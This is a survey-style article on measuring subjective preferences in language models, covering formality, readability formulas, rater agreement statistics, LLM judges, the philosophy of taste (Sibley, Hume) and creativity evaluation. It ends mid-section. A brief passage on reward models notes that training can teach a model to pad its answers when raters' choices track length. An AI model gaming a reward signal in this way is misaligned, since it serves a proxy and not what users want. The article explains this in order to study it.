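# Evaluating subjective preferences such as creativity and tone in language models

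## Measuring a preference: attributes, criteria and judges

People who use language models care about how the text reads as well as whether it is correct. Some want it short, while others want it formal, warm, funny or original. Researchers who test whether models can satisfy these preferences, and companies that train models to satisfy them, need a way to measure the results. A word count is enough to measure length, but there is no comparable count for warmth or originality, so measuring them requires someone's judgment.

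Suppose a shop asks a model to write to a customer whose order has gone missing. One answer is brief and plain:

> The courier has lost your order. A replacement will arrive on Thursday. You do not need to do anything.

Another is warmer and risks a joke:

> I'm so sorry. Your parcel has taken a holiday somewhere between our warehouse and your door. A replacement leaves today and will reach you on Thursday, and this time we are watching it like anxious parents.

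The joking letter is longer, at 39 words against 19, and most people would probably also find it warmer and more inventive. Whether a customer wants those qualities is a separate question. A person waiting for a spare part may want only the date, while a person who ordered a birthday present may like the apology and hate the joke. Which letter is better overall also depends on more than style, since a charming letter is still bad if it gives the wrong delivery date.

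An *attribute* is a property a text has to some degree, such as length, formality or originality. A *preference* is someone's wish for more, less or a certain amount of an attribute in a given situation. Two customers can agree on how warm a letter is, even if one wants it warmer and the other wants it less warm.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, express this distinction geometrically. They score a text on several attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that the text becomes a point in space. What the user wants is another point in that space, and the model's error is the straight-line distance between that point and the text it produced. The error has two components. Miscalibration is moving too far or not far enough in the direction the user asked for, and side effects are movements in directions the user didn't ask for.

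Suppose the plain letter scores 0.5 for formality and 0.5 for length, and the shop wants formality raised to 0.8 with the length unchanged. The model returns a letter at 0.7 for formality and 0.3 for length. Formality is 0.1 short of the target, a third of the change the shop wanted. Length has also dropped by 0.2, which the shop didn't ask for, and this unrequested change is about 0.71 of the total distance the text moved. Chang and colleagues measured the same ratio on rewriting tasks, and the median was 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models they tried. They could calculate it because all four of their attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) have formulas. They chose such attributes so that an error would reflect the model under test and not the scorer.

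Where no formula exists, a researcher can show human raters a preference and ask them to judge how well an answer fits it. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) did this with paid online workers. Each worker saw a question, two answers and a pair of numbers giving equal weight to helpfulness and verbosity, then picked the answer closer to that preference. The majority of three workers decided each case. In principle, this keeps the workers' own tastes out, but the instructions defined verbosity as how *appropriate* the length was, neither too short nor too long. That definition already contains a preference, and a worker cannot tell from it whether the imagined user wants a longer answer.

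In large datasets, too, ratings of overall quality can differ from ratings of single attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each of about 21,000 answers for helpfulness and four other attributes. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. Readers may still care about length, because the correlation would also be near zero if half of them wanted longer answers and half wanted shorter ones. In the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the guidelines steered raters towards the substance of the answers, and only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned stylistic factors. Overall verdicts collected under such guidelines are therefore poor evidence about tone.

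### Criteria, and whether they capture anything

An *operational criterion* is a stated procedure that anyone can follow to determine whether, or how far, a text has an attribute. "Under fifty words" already specifies such a procedure, but someone has to create one for "warm". In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from the social sciences, which have measured contested concepts such as ideology and democracy for more than fifty years. The researcher starts with the loose set of meanings a word has, narrows it to an explicit definition tied to observable features, and then writes the scoring rules or instructions for raters. In their running example, text that demeans social groups, they choose particular groups, list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and have people count those patterns in each output.

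Someone could measure the warmth of a letter to a customer by counting apologies, first-person sentences and mentions of the customer's trouble. Careful raters would get nearly the same total, but a letter with four apologies and no delivery date would score very well even though the customer might think it insincere. Part of the difficulty is softness, the extent to which a description such as "original" has several valid interpretations. Defining it means choosing one interpretation and dropping the rest. Wallach and colleagues want the definition written out separately from the scoring procedure so that people who are not engineers can object to that choice.

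*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. Reliability, a weaker property, is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a measure that was reliable but not valid. The measure was meant to count hallucinations, defined as falsehoods that a model asserts, in a system of several models working together. The scoring procedure counted any incompatible statement, so a model that reported a teammate's mistake could be marked as hallucinating. Three capable language models all reproduced the result when scoring in the same way. A better scorer would not have helped, because the scoring question itself was wrong. The errors fell unevenly across the conditions being compared, which biased the comparison.

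*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading conferences. Of the articles presenting them, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

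### How a measure becomes a target

A poor measure does more damage once developers train on it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with people comparing outputs. For the dataset in Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five raters per sample chose among six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or rejected both. Developers then use such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs. It learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into strength scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them without a person having to read them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

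In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human comparisons with an automatic check of the answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that when a user asks for an engaging story, no such check exists for its creativity, pace or plot. Developers therefore rely heavily on human choices to judge the attributes that are hardest to define.

A reward model has to reduce many influences on a rater's choice to one number. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on these training methods, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. Suppose raters tend to choose the joking letter over the plain one. The reward model is given their choices but not their reasons, which may have been the apology, the joke or the length. Training will favour whichever feature best predicts the choices across the whole dataset,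 so if that feature is length, the language model learns to pad its answers.

Length would then be a *confound*, a feature that affects judgments but isn't the quality being tested. To guard against this, *HelpSteer2* trains a reward model that returns five separate scores, including one for verbosity, so that it can learn length apart from helpfulness. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it picks the answer marked as better in the test data. This accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", does little to show whether the model has avoided confounds.

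An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a person. Training fixes the standard a reward model applies, whereas a researcher sets an LLM judge's criterion in the prompt, and so can ask about warmth and then about formality without training anything. In Bean and colleagues' review of articles up to 2024, 17.1% of benchmarks used an LLM judge at least in part, and 13.0% used human ratings.

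A convenient judge may still respond to the wrong features of a text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test for this with small edits. The verdict should change when an edit is relevant to the criterion and stay the same when it is not. For example, rewriting the lost-order letter in a more formal register should affect a verdict on its tone but not one on its accuracy. Testing only irrelevant edits would not be enough, because a judge that gave every text the same mark would pass.

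In the experiment, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At a matched level of steadiness, they kept their verdict on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The experiment did not cover tone, but it gives good reason to distrust steadiness as evidence of validity. Steadiness is still worth checking, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) requires a judge to give consistent ratings across reworded prompts before anyone compares it with people.

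### Agreement beyond chance

The usual sign that human ratings are reliable is *inter-rater agreement*, or how often independent raters give the same judgment. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading because raters who guess will also agree some of the time.

Take two raters who read 100 pairs of letters and say which of each pair, A or B, is warmer. They agree on 70. Each picks A half the time, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other they would both say A on about 25 pairs and both say B on about 25, which makes an expected agreement of 0.50. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

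κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces two common sets of verbal labels for kappa values, both of which put 0.40 at the top of "fair", and adds that what counts as good depends on the use.

The correction for chance is largest when both raters favour the same option. If both had picked A on 80 of the 100 pairs, the agreement expected by chance would be 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 70 matches would give a kappa of only 0.06. In an extreme example from Bland, one observer answers "no" every time and the other answers "no" 80 times in 100. They agree on 80% of cases, but kappa is zero. This makes kappa hard to compare across datasets, because it is small whenever one category is rare, even if the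 raters seldom make mistakes.

Basic kappa handles two raters and treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters, copes with texts that some raters skipped, and works on ordered scales. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

To compute alpha, one pairs the ratings that each text received and gives each pair a penalty based on how far apart the ratings are. If the steps of a five-point warmth scale are equal, the penalty is the squared difference, so ratings of 2 and 3 get a penalty of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 get a penalty of 16. If the scale gives only an order, the penalty depends on how many of the ratings in the data lie between the two values. The expected disagreement comes from pairing all the ratings regardless of text. For the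 two raters who agreed on 70 pairs, alpha is 0.403, practically the same as kappa.

A dataset's measured reliability can depend on whether its grades are treated as ordered. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give an example in which five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about an election, from 0 (the challenger looks like a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). Not every observer read every article, so there were 159 ratings out of a possible 200. Alpha is 0.48 when the four grades are treated as unrelated categories, but 0.76 when they are treated as ordered, because most of the disagreements were a single step apart. Hayes and Krippendorff call even 0.76 only "a modest degree of reliability", and social scientists commonly ask for 0.80 before they rely on such data.

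The *HelpSteer2* figures use weighted kappa, which penalises wide gaps between ratings more heavily. In the first round of collection, agreement was 0.465 on helpfulness and only 0.342 on verbosity, even though verbosity sounds close to a word count. The final figures were 0.791 and 0.548. The rise came partly from clearer guidelines and partly from leaving about half of all the ratings out of the final dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.89, after removing outlying ratings and dropping samples with wide disagreement because these might be "overly subjective". Like the final *HelpSteer2* figures, this one measures agreement only among the ratings that the researchers kept.

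## Which preferences have clear criteria and which depend on taste

Two raters who disagree about a letter may be judging different things. Suppose the shop with the missing parcel asks for something more original. "Original" has several meanings, so one rater may look for an idea nobody has used before while the other looks for unusual phrasing, and each may be right about what they looked for. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed the same problem in literary criticism. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he observed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but when critics discuss particular works, they turn out to mean different things by those words.

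It is harder to write a clear criterion for "funny". Both raters can agree that a funny letter is one that amuses its reader, and still disagree about the parcel's holiday because only one of them laughed. A preference is *taste-dependent* when only a reader's response can settle whether a text satisfies it, and competent readers may differ.

The raters agree on what "short" means and can count the words, but they may disagree about whether 39 words is short enough.

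The shop can settle some of these disputes by explaining which sense of "original" it means or by replacing "short" with "under 30 words". It can't do the same for "funny", because however fully it describes the joke it wants, someone still has to find it funny.

Many preferences are subjective in more than one of these ways. The table applies the three tests to ten common preferences, and some of the entries are debatable.

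| Preference | Does the word have several meanings? | Does it depend on a reader's response? | Do people dispute the right amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Barely (do headings count?) | No | Only if the user gives no number |
| Bullet points | Barely (do numbered lists count?) | No | Yes: when to use a list, and how long |
| Reading level | Yes: a formula's grade, comprehension, or ease of reading | Comprehension needs readers, but not their taste | Yes: it depends on the audience |
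| Formality | Somewhat: vocabulary, grammar, or social distance | Partly | Yes |
| Politeness | Yes: courteous phrases, or real consideration | Partly, and it varies with culture | Yes: too much can seem cold |
| Clarity | Yes: plain words, logical order, or no ambiguity | Partly, though a test can show whether readers understood | Rarely |
| Warmth | Yes: friendliness, sympathy, or concern | Yes | Yes |
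| Humour | Somewhat: wit, silliness, or irony | Yes | Yes, and often the right amount is none |
| Creativity | Yes: new, surprising, or apt | Yes | Yes: more in a poem than in a safety notice |
| Literary quality | Yes: style, depth, or structure | Yes | Rarely |

Only the word limit and the bullet points have an operational criterion that nearly everyone would accept. Researchers can write criteria for most of the others, as Chang and colleagues did for formality, but people can still disagree about whether those criteria are good.

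### A formula for reading level

Reading level looks like one of the safer rows, because researchers have had formulas for it for generations. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, worked out for the United States Navy. They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, followed by passages from Navy training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for instance, if half the people who read at ninth-grade level could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. Kincaid and colleagues graded 18 passages in this way and then fitted an equation that predicts the grade from the length of the sentences and the words:

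grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Take the first sentence of the shop's plain letter:

> The courier has lost your order.

It has 6 words and 9 syllables, so the grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 4.45, which is the level of a child of about ten. Here is a stiffer version:

> Unfortunately, the courier company has misplaced your order during transportation.

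This one has 10 words and 24 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 2.4 − 15.59 = 16.63, the level of a university graduate, although few adults would find it much harder than the original. The formula can also fail in the opposite direction:

> The box the van the firm sent brought got lost.

All 10 words have one syllable, so the grade is 3.9 + 11.8 − 15.59 = 0.11. By this measure, a child who has barely started school could read the sentence. Most adults will have to read it twice to work out that the firm sent a van, the van brought a box, and the box got lost. The formula has no term for grammar apart from sentence length, so *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, written for the US health agency AHRQ, tells writers to look for difficult short words and for short sentences with complex syntax.

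Longer texts average out some of these oddities, but the formula is far off even on some of the passages that Kincaid and colleagues used to derive it. It put a passage about rope at grade 11.8, but the Navy readers' results put it at 16.1. A passage about washing clothes in sea water scored 8.2 and tested at 10.9, while one on when to salute scored 9.3 and tested at 5.8.

A writer can also improve the readability score without helping the reader. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, rewrote eight passages with simpler words and sentences, which cut the average grade level from 11.3 to 5.5. Across five experiments with Navy recruits, the rewriting made a practical difference to comprehension only once, for weaker readers who had to answer questions without the text in front of them. Even then, only the version with simpler vocabulary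 and unchanged sentences helped, and it had lowered the grade level least, to 9.6. Readable writing tends to have short words and sentences, perhaps because careful writers use them and also organise their material well, but shortening them does not by itself make a text easier to understand.

"Reading level" can refer to how easily people read a text as well as how well they understand it. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) studied this ease in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*. They recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading paragraphs from 30 newspaper articles, some in the original and some in a version that language teachers had simplified. When reading is easier, people spend less time on each word, skip more words and look back less often. For each text, the researchers compared how much the simplification had eased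 reading with how much it had changed the readability score.

The correlations were low, and many were not statistically significant, for the traditional formulas, two commercial systems used in education, and language models including GPT-5. Simple properties of words did better, and the best predictor overall tended to be surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is given the words before it. Most of the methods looked better when Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared texts on different topics, because the scores partly tracked the subject matter. Comparing two versions of the same text controls for this.

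A user who asks for grade 6 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula has stated a clear criterion, unlike one who asks for something a twelve-year-old can follow. Clear criteria can also conflict. The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* points out that bulleted lists help readers, yet readability formulas score them as harder. The formulas treat everything between two full stops as one sentence, so a list without full stops counts as a single long sentence. A model that uses bullet points as requested may therefore miss a request for a low grade.

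### Measuring how many meanings a description has

Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, tried to measure directly how much a criterion depends on taste. They assembled 50 descriptions of school essays, ranging from "Proper nouns are capitalized" to "The writing shows creative flair". A language model drafted the descriptions, and the researchers screened them by hand.

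Before learning what softness was, each of the study's 62 participants wrote one sentence about how they would interpret or measure each of ten descriptions. They then learned the definition, rated ten other descriptions from 1 (one interpretation) to 5 (many interpretations, with no natural starting point), and sorted eight sets of three from least to most soft. Two coders grouped the written interpretations, putting two together if they would pick out the same essays. Descriptions with higher softness ratings had drawn more distinct interpretations, with a correlation of 0.73. Nobody rated a description they had interpreted, so participants could not simply have been remembering how hard it was to interpret.

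Individual participants did not agree closely about softness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, far below the usual standard of 0.80. But when Holter and colleagues averaged the ratings, the order of the descriptions closely matched the order from the sorting task, with a correlation of 0.91. Averaging removes much of the difference between people who rate high and people who rate low. The wide range of descriptions must have helped too, since almost anyone would rate capital letters as less soft than creative flair. Participants did not separate the two softest levels that the researchers had built into the set.

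Asking people about every new description would be slow, so Holter and colleagues also built an automatic estimator. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes ten readings of the description, each with a short label and a procedure that someone could apply to an essay. For "well structured", one reading might be a topic sentence in every paragraph and another a logical order of paragraphs.
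2. A smaller model turns each label into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that labels with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The program compares every pair of embeddings and enters the similarities in a ten-by-ten table, with 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for identical ones.
4. It divides the table by ten and computes its eigenvalues, written λ, which add up to 1 and show how the variety is shared among independent directions of meaning. The Vendi score, V = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), converts these shares into an effective number of different readings.
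5. It rescales the result to run from 0 to 100: softness = 100 × (V − 1) / 9.

Softness ranges from 0, when all ten labels are identical and V is 1, to 100, when all ten are unrelated and V is 10. If five labels express one reading and five express an unrelated one, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are zero, so V is 2 and the softness is 11. If the split is nine to one, V is 1.38 and the softness is 4, so a single odd reading barely affects the score.

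Averaged over three runs, the estimates correlated at 0.74 with the human ratings, about as well as the count of human interpretations did. That is a good result for a cheap procedure, but the evidence comes only from school essays. The human interpretations are also an unreliable reference. The two coders' groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.24, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the overlap expected by chance. Their counts differed by at most one group for 70% of the descriptions, so they roughly agreed on how many readings there were but not on which ones.

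The estimator showed further problems when Holter and colleagues used it in a system that asks people what they mean and then writes small programs to score essays. The softness score rose in 46% of the steps from one answer to the next. When one participant explained that strong reasoning required empirical evidence, credible sources and integration of the findings, the score rose from 39 to 62. New requirements can bring new ambiguities, as Holter and colleagues suggest, but the score might also rise simply because the description mentions more topics.

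Even a perfect estimator of this sort would detect only disputes that arise because a criterion has several meanings. Readers might all interpret "makes the reader laugh" the same way, which would give it a low score, and still disagree about which jokes are funny. The estimator also misses nearly all disputes about amounts, because the language model is instructed to treat different thresholds as incidental, and labels such as "word count above 500" and "word count above 1000" have similar embeddings. That difference matters to a user who wanted 500 words and got 1,000.

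Choosing an interpretation of a preference does not guarantee a good measure of it either. In the study, 63% of the scoring programs produced relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave a zero to more than half of a sample of 200 essays. Participants had nevertheless accepted about nine in ten of the attributes they were offered. One participant found the system's questions frustrating and wrote of "coming up against its fundamental absence of taste".

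### Sibley's argument against rules for taste

The philosopher Frank Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, gave a reason to think that better questions would not resolve that complaint, though it might be only about one system's clumsy questions.

Sibley divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyesight, hearing and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters or that a painting is mostly blue. Seeing that a poem is tightly knit or that a picture is serene also takes taste, by which he means an ability to notice things rather than a liking for them. He calls the words that take this ability to apply *aesthetic terms*.

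Aesthetic qualities still depend on plain features. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colour and its curves, and a good critic can often point to the features responsible. This raises the hope of a rule that leads from the features to the quality, and Sibley considers the kinds of rule that might do it:

- **Strict conditions.** Anything with four equal sides and four right angles is square, and nothing else is. "Graceful" has no such definition, because different things are graceful for different reasons.
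- **Features that add up.** No single ability is necessary for intelligence, but skill at chess can only count in its favour, and a person with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. A description of a vase never reaches that point. It can be pale, slim and gently curved and still turn out to be insipid, since almost the same features go with insipidity as with delicacy.
- **Conditions with exceptions.** An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud cancels it. With a vase, even the assurance that nothing counts against delicacy would not guarantee that it is delicate.

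Sibley concludes that no set of non-aesthetic features is ever enough to establish that an aesthetic term applies. Such features can rule a term out, however. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish.

His examples help classify the entries in the table. He lists "discourteous" with "intelligent" among the words that undeniably apply once there is enough evidence. A checklist is therefore more likely to work for politeness than for elegance. Literary quality raises a separate issue. Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, distinguishes aesthetic judgments from *verdicts*, which are purely evaluative. Two readers could agree that a story is spare and sombre and still disagree about how good it is.

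Sibley imagines a person who lacks taste and hides it by working out rules from careful observation. This person is often right, but a slight change in the object may make the rules fail. Such rules might seem good enough for evaluating language models, at least until developers train a model on them.

Critics can challenge Sibley on the exceptions he admits. He grants that thinner glass is often more delicate, and that describing a face as having one red eye, a warty nose and a twisted mouth may be enough to justify calling it "ugly". He dismisses these cases as marginal, but a test of language models may well be marginal in the same way. If every text in the test is a short apology to a customer, a rule could work for those apologies and still fail for writing in general.

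Another objection is that the rule exists but is too complicated for anyone to state. Sibley replies that the same colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another, so no feature has a fixed weight. This works well against a checklist that adds up points, but less well against a rule about combinations of features, since Sibley himself says that the quality depends on the exact combination. His argument is about what justifies a judgment. It does not rule out that a statistical model trained on many examples could predict readers' judgments well without justifying any of them.

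Sibley's argument may also be circular. He defines aesthetic terms as those that need taste, and then says that the absence of rules is part of what "taste" means. If someone found a rule for "delicate", he could reply that the word was no longer an aesthetic term, and he says nearly this about some uses of "delicate" to describe glass.

Philosophers who accept the thesis disagree about what follows from it. *Aesthetic Appraisal* defends the claim about sufficient conditions and calls the common rebuttals specious. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* goes further and argues that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable even between very similar works, so comparisons have no rational basis either. If that is correct, a rater who picks the more elegant of two letters has no rational basis for the choice. Raters might still agree with one another, and a researcher could measure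 how often they do.

### What a judgment of taste can get right

Hume observes that, even if no rule decides matters of taste, nobody consistently holds that "all sentiment is right". The argument for that view is that a feeling of pleasure is not about anything beyond itself, so it cannot be wrong. Yet in Hume's day, a critic who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would have seemed as absurd as a person who thought a molehill as high as a mountain.

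Hume's solution is to define the standard of taste as the joint verdict of good judges. These judges need good sense, delicacy (the ability to detect small differences), practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. To illustrate delicacy, he borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one says it has a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

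Hume's standard of taste seems to require knowing who the good judges are before knowing which works are good. He answers that whether a judge is practiced or prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This is fairly convincing for practice, since a researcher can ask raters how much poetry they read. It is weaker for delicacy, the ability to notice fine details, because texts seldom contain anything like the key on a leather thong in Hume's story, which was found at the bottom of a cask after two tasters had noticed iron and leather in the wine.

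Hume argues that even good judges will disagree when their temperaments or societies differ. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some readers love concise writing while others love ornament. Hume calls such differences "entirely blameless on both sides" and says no standard can settle them.

Philosophers use the term *faultless disagreement* for a dispute in which one person says a joke is funny, another says it isn't, and neither is mistaken. The idea fits everyday experience but is hard to state without contradiction. If each person means only "funny to me", both can be right, but they aren't disagreeing. If they do contradict each other, one of them seems to be wrong, unless the truth of "it is funny" varies with the taste of whoever is judging, as some philosophers believe. Kant's view of beauty leaves less room for such variation. According to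 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, he held that a judgment of taste must be subjective and must also claim universality, so a person who calls a poem beautiful is saying more than that they enjoyed it.

These accounts differ on which raters have made an error. Suppose two raters give the letter a low mark for humour, one because they don't realise that the parcel's holiday is a joke, and the other because they see the joke but dislike humour in an apology. Sibley and Hume could say that the first rater missed something in the letter. The second rater has missed nothing, and may be in a faultless disagreement with a rater who laughed.

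Hume says that a critic of a speech must put himself in the place of its intended audience, so a rater should read the shop's letter as the customer waiting for the parcel would. But he also says that people try and fail to share the feelings of someone whose age and temperament differ from their own. A rater who can easily imagine having lost a parcel may still be unable to imagine having the customer's sense of humour.

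## Creativity: what is judged and how it has been measured

Creativity is subjective in all three ways the table sets out, but psychologists still needed a definition for research. The usual one, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012), requires a creative product to be both original and effective. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (2004), requires an idea to be new, surprising and valuable.

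Take three possible answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time":

> Lamp vq7 of the if Thursday krill.

> Time is a river that carries us all to the sea.

> Time is a landlord who lets himself in while you are out and moves everything an inch.

The random string is original, since nobody has written it before, but it is useless as a metaphor, so it fails on effectiveness and on Boden's criterion of value. The river is effective because any reader understands it, but it fails on originality because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The landlord passes both tests for a reader who recognises the feeling of finding life slightly changed without having noticed it happen. A reader who sees only an odd remark about property will judge it original but ineffective, like the random string.

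Boden's criterion of surprise matters for comparisons such as "Time is a canal", which may be new and makes sense, but is too close to "Time is a river" to surprise anyone.

Neither definition specifies what a text has to differ from. A child who has never come across the river metaphor may find it wonderful. Effectiveness depends on the text's purpose, so the parcel's holiday may work as a joke but fail as an apology. Anyone who tests creativity must first decide what the text will be compared with and what it is for.

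Evaluators also have to decide whether it matters how a text was produced. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) point out in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* that a language model's text can count as creative under definitions based only on the product, but not under those that include the process and the creator. A user who wants a better letter needs only the text to be creative, and the measures in this section all concern the text.

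Readers' ratings fit the two-part definition fairly well. In *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), five people rated 200 short Persian literary texts. Their creativity ratings correlated at 0.58 with originality and 0.57 with attractiveness, but only 0.25 with elaboration, or richness of development. However, readers can find a story creative without enjoying it. In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng), 115 people each rated one of 12 AI-written stories for creativity and enjoyment. The two ratings correlated at 0.76, but 16 people rated their story high on creativity and low on enjoyment, while four did the reverse. The study is less clear about what makes a story seem creative, because its abstract puts novelty first but a model in its appendix gives more weight to emotional resonance.

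### One creative text or many different ones

A reader can judge the creativity of a single text but needs a set of texts to judge variety. A customer who gets a letter joking about a parcel's holiday may find it creative even if every other shop is sending the same joke, because the customer sees only one letter. Fifty letters could also all be different and still be dull. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, therefore have a model write several stories from one prompt and reward differences in genre, style, tone and names across the group.

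The two properties affect each other because originality depends on what else exists. Comparing time to a landlord, for example, would soon become a cliché if every model did it.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, and chose 100 of them for the main experiment. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. They turned every answer into an embedding, a numerical summary of meaning like the one Holter and colleagues used for softness. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

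In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, though Jiang and colleagues also found a smaller cluster of answers that compared it to a weaver.

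A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues report 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but say this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original answers, using pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same sort of prose. The models' answers in general passed 0.8 two to three times as often, however, so this does not account for all of the similarity.

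Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were no more varied than it suggested. In new answers from 15 models on twelve topics, time had the least variety within each model, so it was also a favourable example for showing similarity.

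Neither study has a matched set of human answers, so the experiments show that models repeat themselves and one another, but not that they do so more than people would. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a crowd of people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers, but did not use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models.

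### Expert judges with no definition

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way to measure creativity without telling the judges what it is. Under her *Consensual Assessment Technique*, a product is creative to the extent that suitable judges, working separately, agree that it is. A researcher who follows the technique would:

1. choose judges who know the field, such as poets for poems;
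2. have them rate alone, without discussing the works;
3. ask them to rate each work relative to the others in the set, and not against the greatest works in the field;
4. leave the meaning of "creative" to the judges, and check afterwards how well they agreed.

The researcher deliberately leaves creativity undefined. If the researcher had defined it as unusual vocabulary, the judges might agree closely just because they could all spot rare words. Agreement without a definition is better evidence that they recognise something in common. Leaving out the definition also means the researcher does not have to choose one meaning of a vague word and drop the rest.

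Relative ratings help judges be consistent, but each score depends on the other stories in the set. A story that gets five out of seven among school exercises might get two among published fiction. To add a new model to an old comparison, a researcher would need judges to rate the old and new stories together.

Agreement can also mislead, because judges who all prefer polished prose will agree with one another while their scores measure polish. An example is *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, in which Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas had 60 people and 60 models write stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two graduate students with creative writing experience, online workers and three LLM judges rated the stories. The researchers say they followed Amabile's method, which gives judges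 no definitions, but they defined creativity and the other qualities for the human raters.

The LLM judges agreed with one another closely, with a reliability between 0.86 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the two experts. Yet the LLM judges rated the models' stories as more creative than people's, while the experts' ratings tended to follow automatic measures of novelty and diversity on which people's stories scored higher. Agreement is evidence of creativity only if the judges are suitable, so the technique depends on its first step, choosing the judges, and researchers still dispute how much expertise a judge needs.

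### Fourteen yes-or-no tests for stories

Another approach is to break creativity into questions. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) starts from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use on people. In a typical task, people list unusual uses for an object. Psychologists score the answers on fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality, and elaboration (how much detail).

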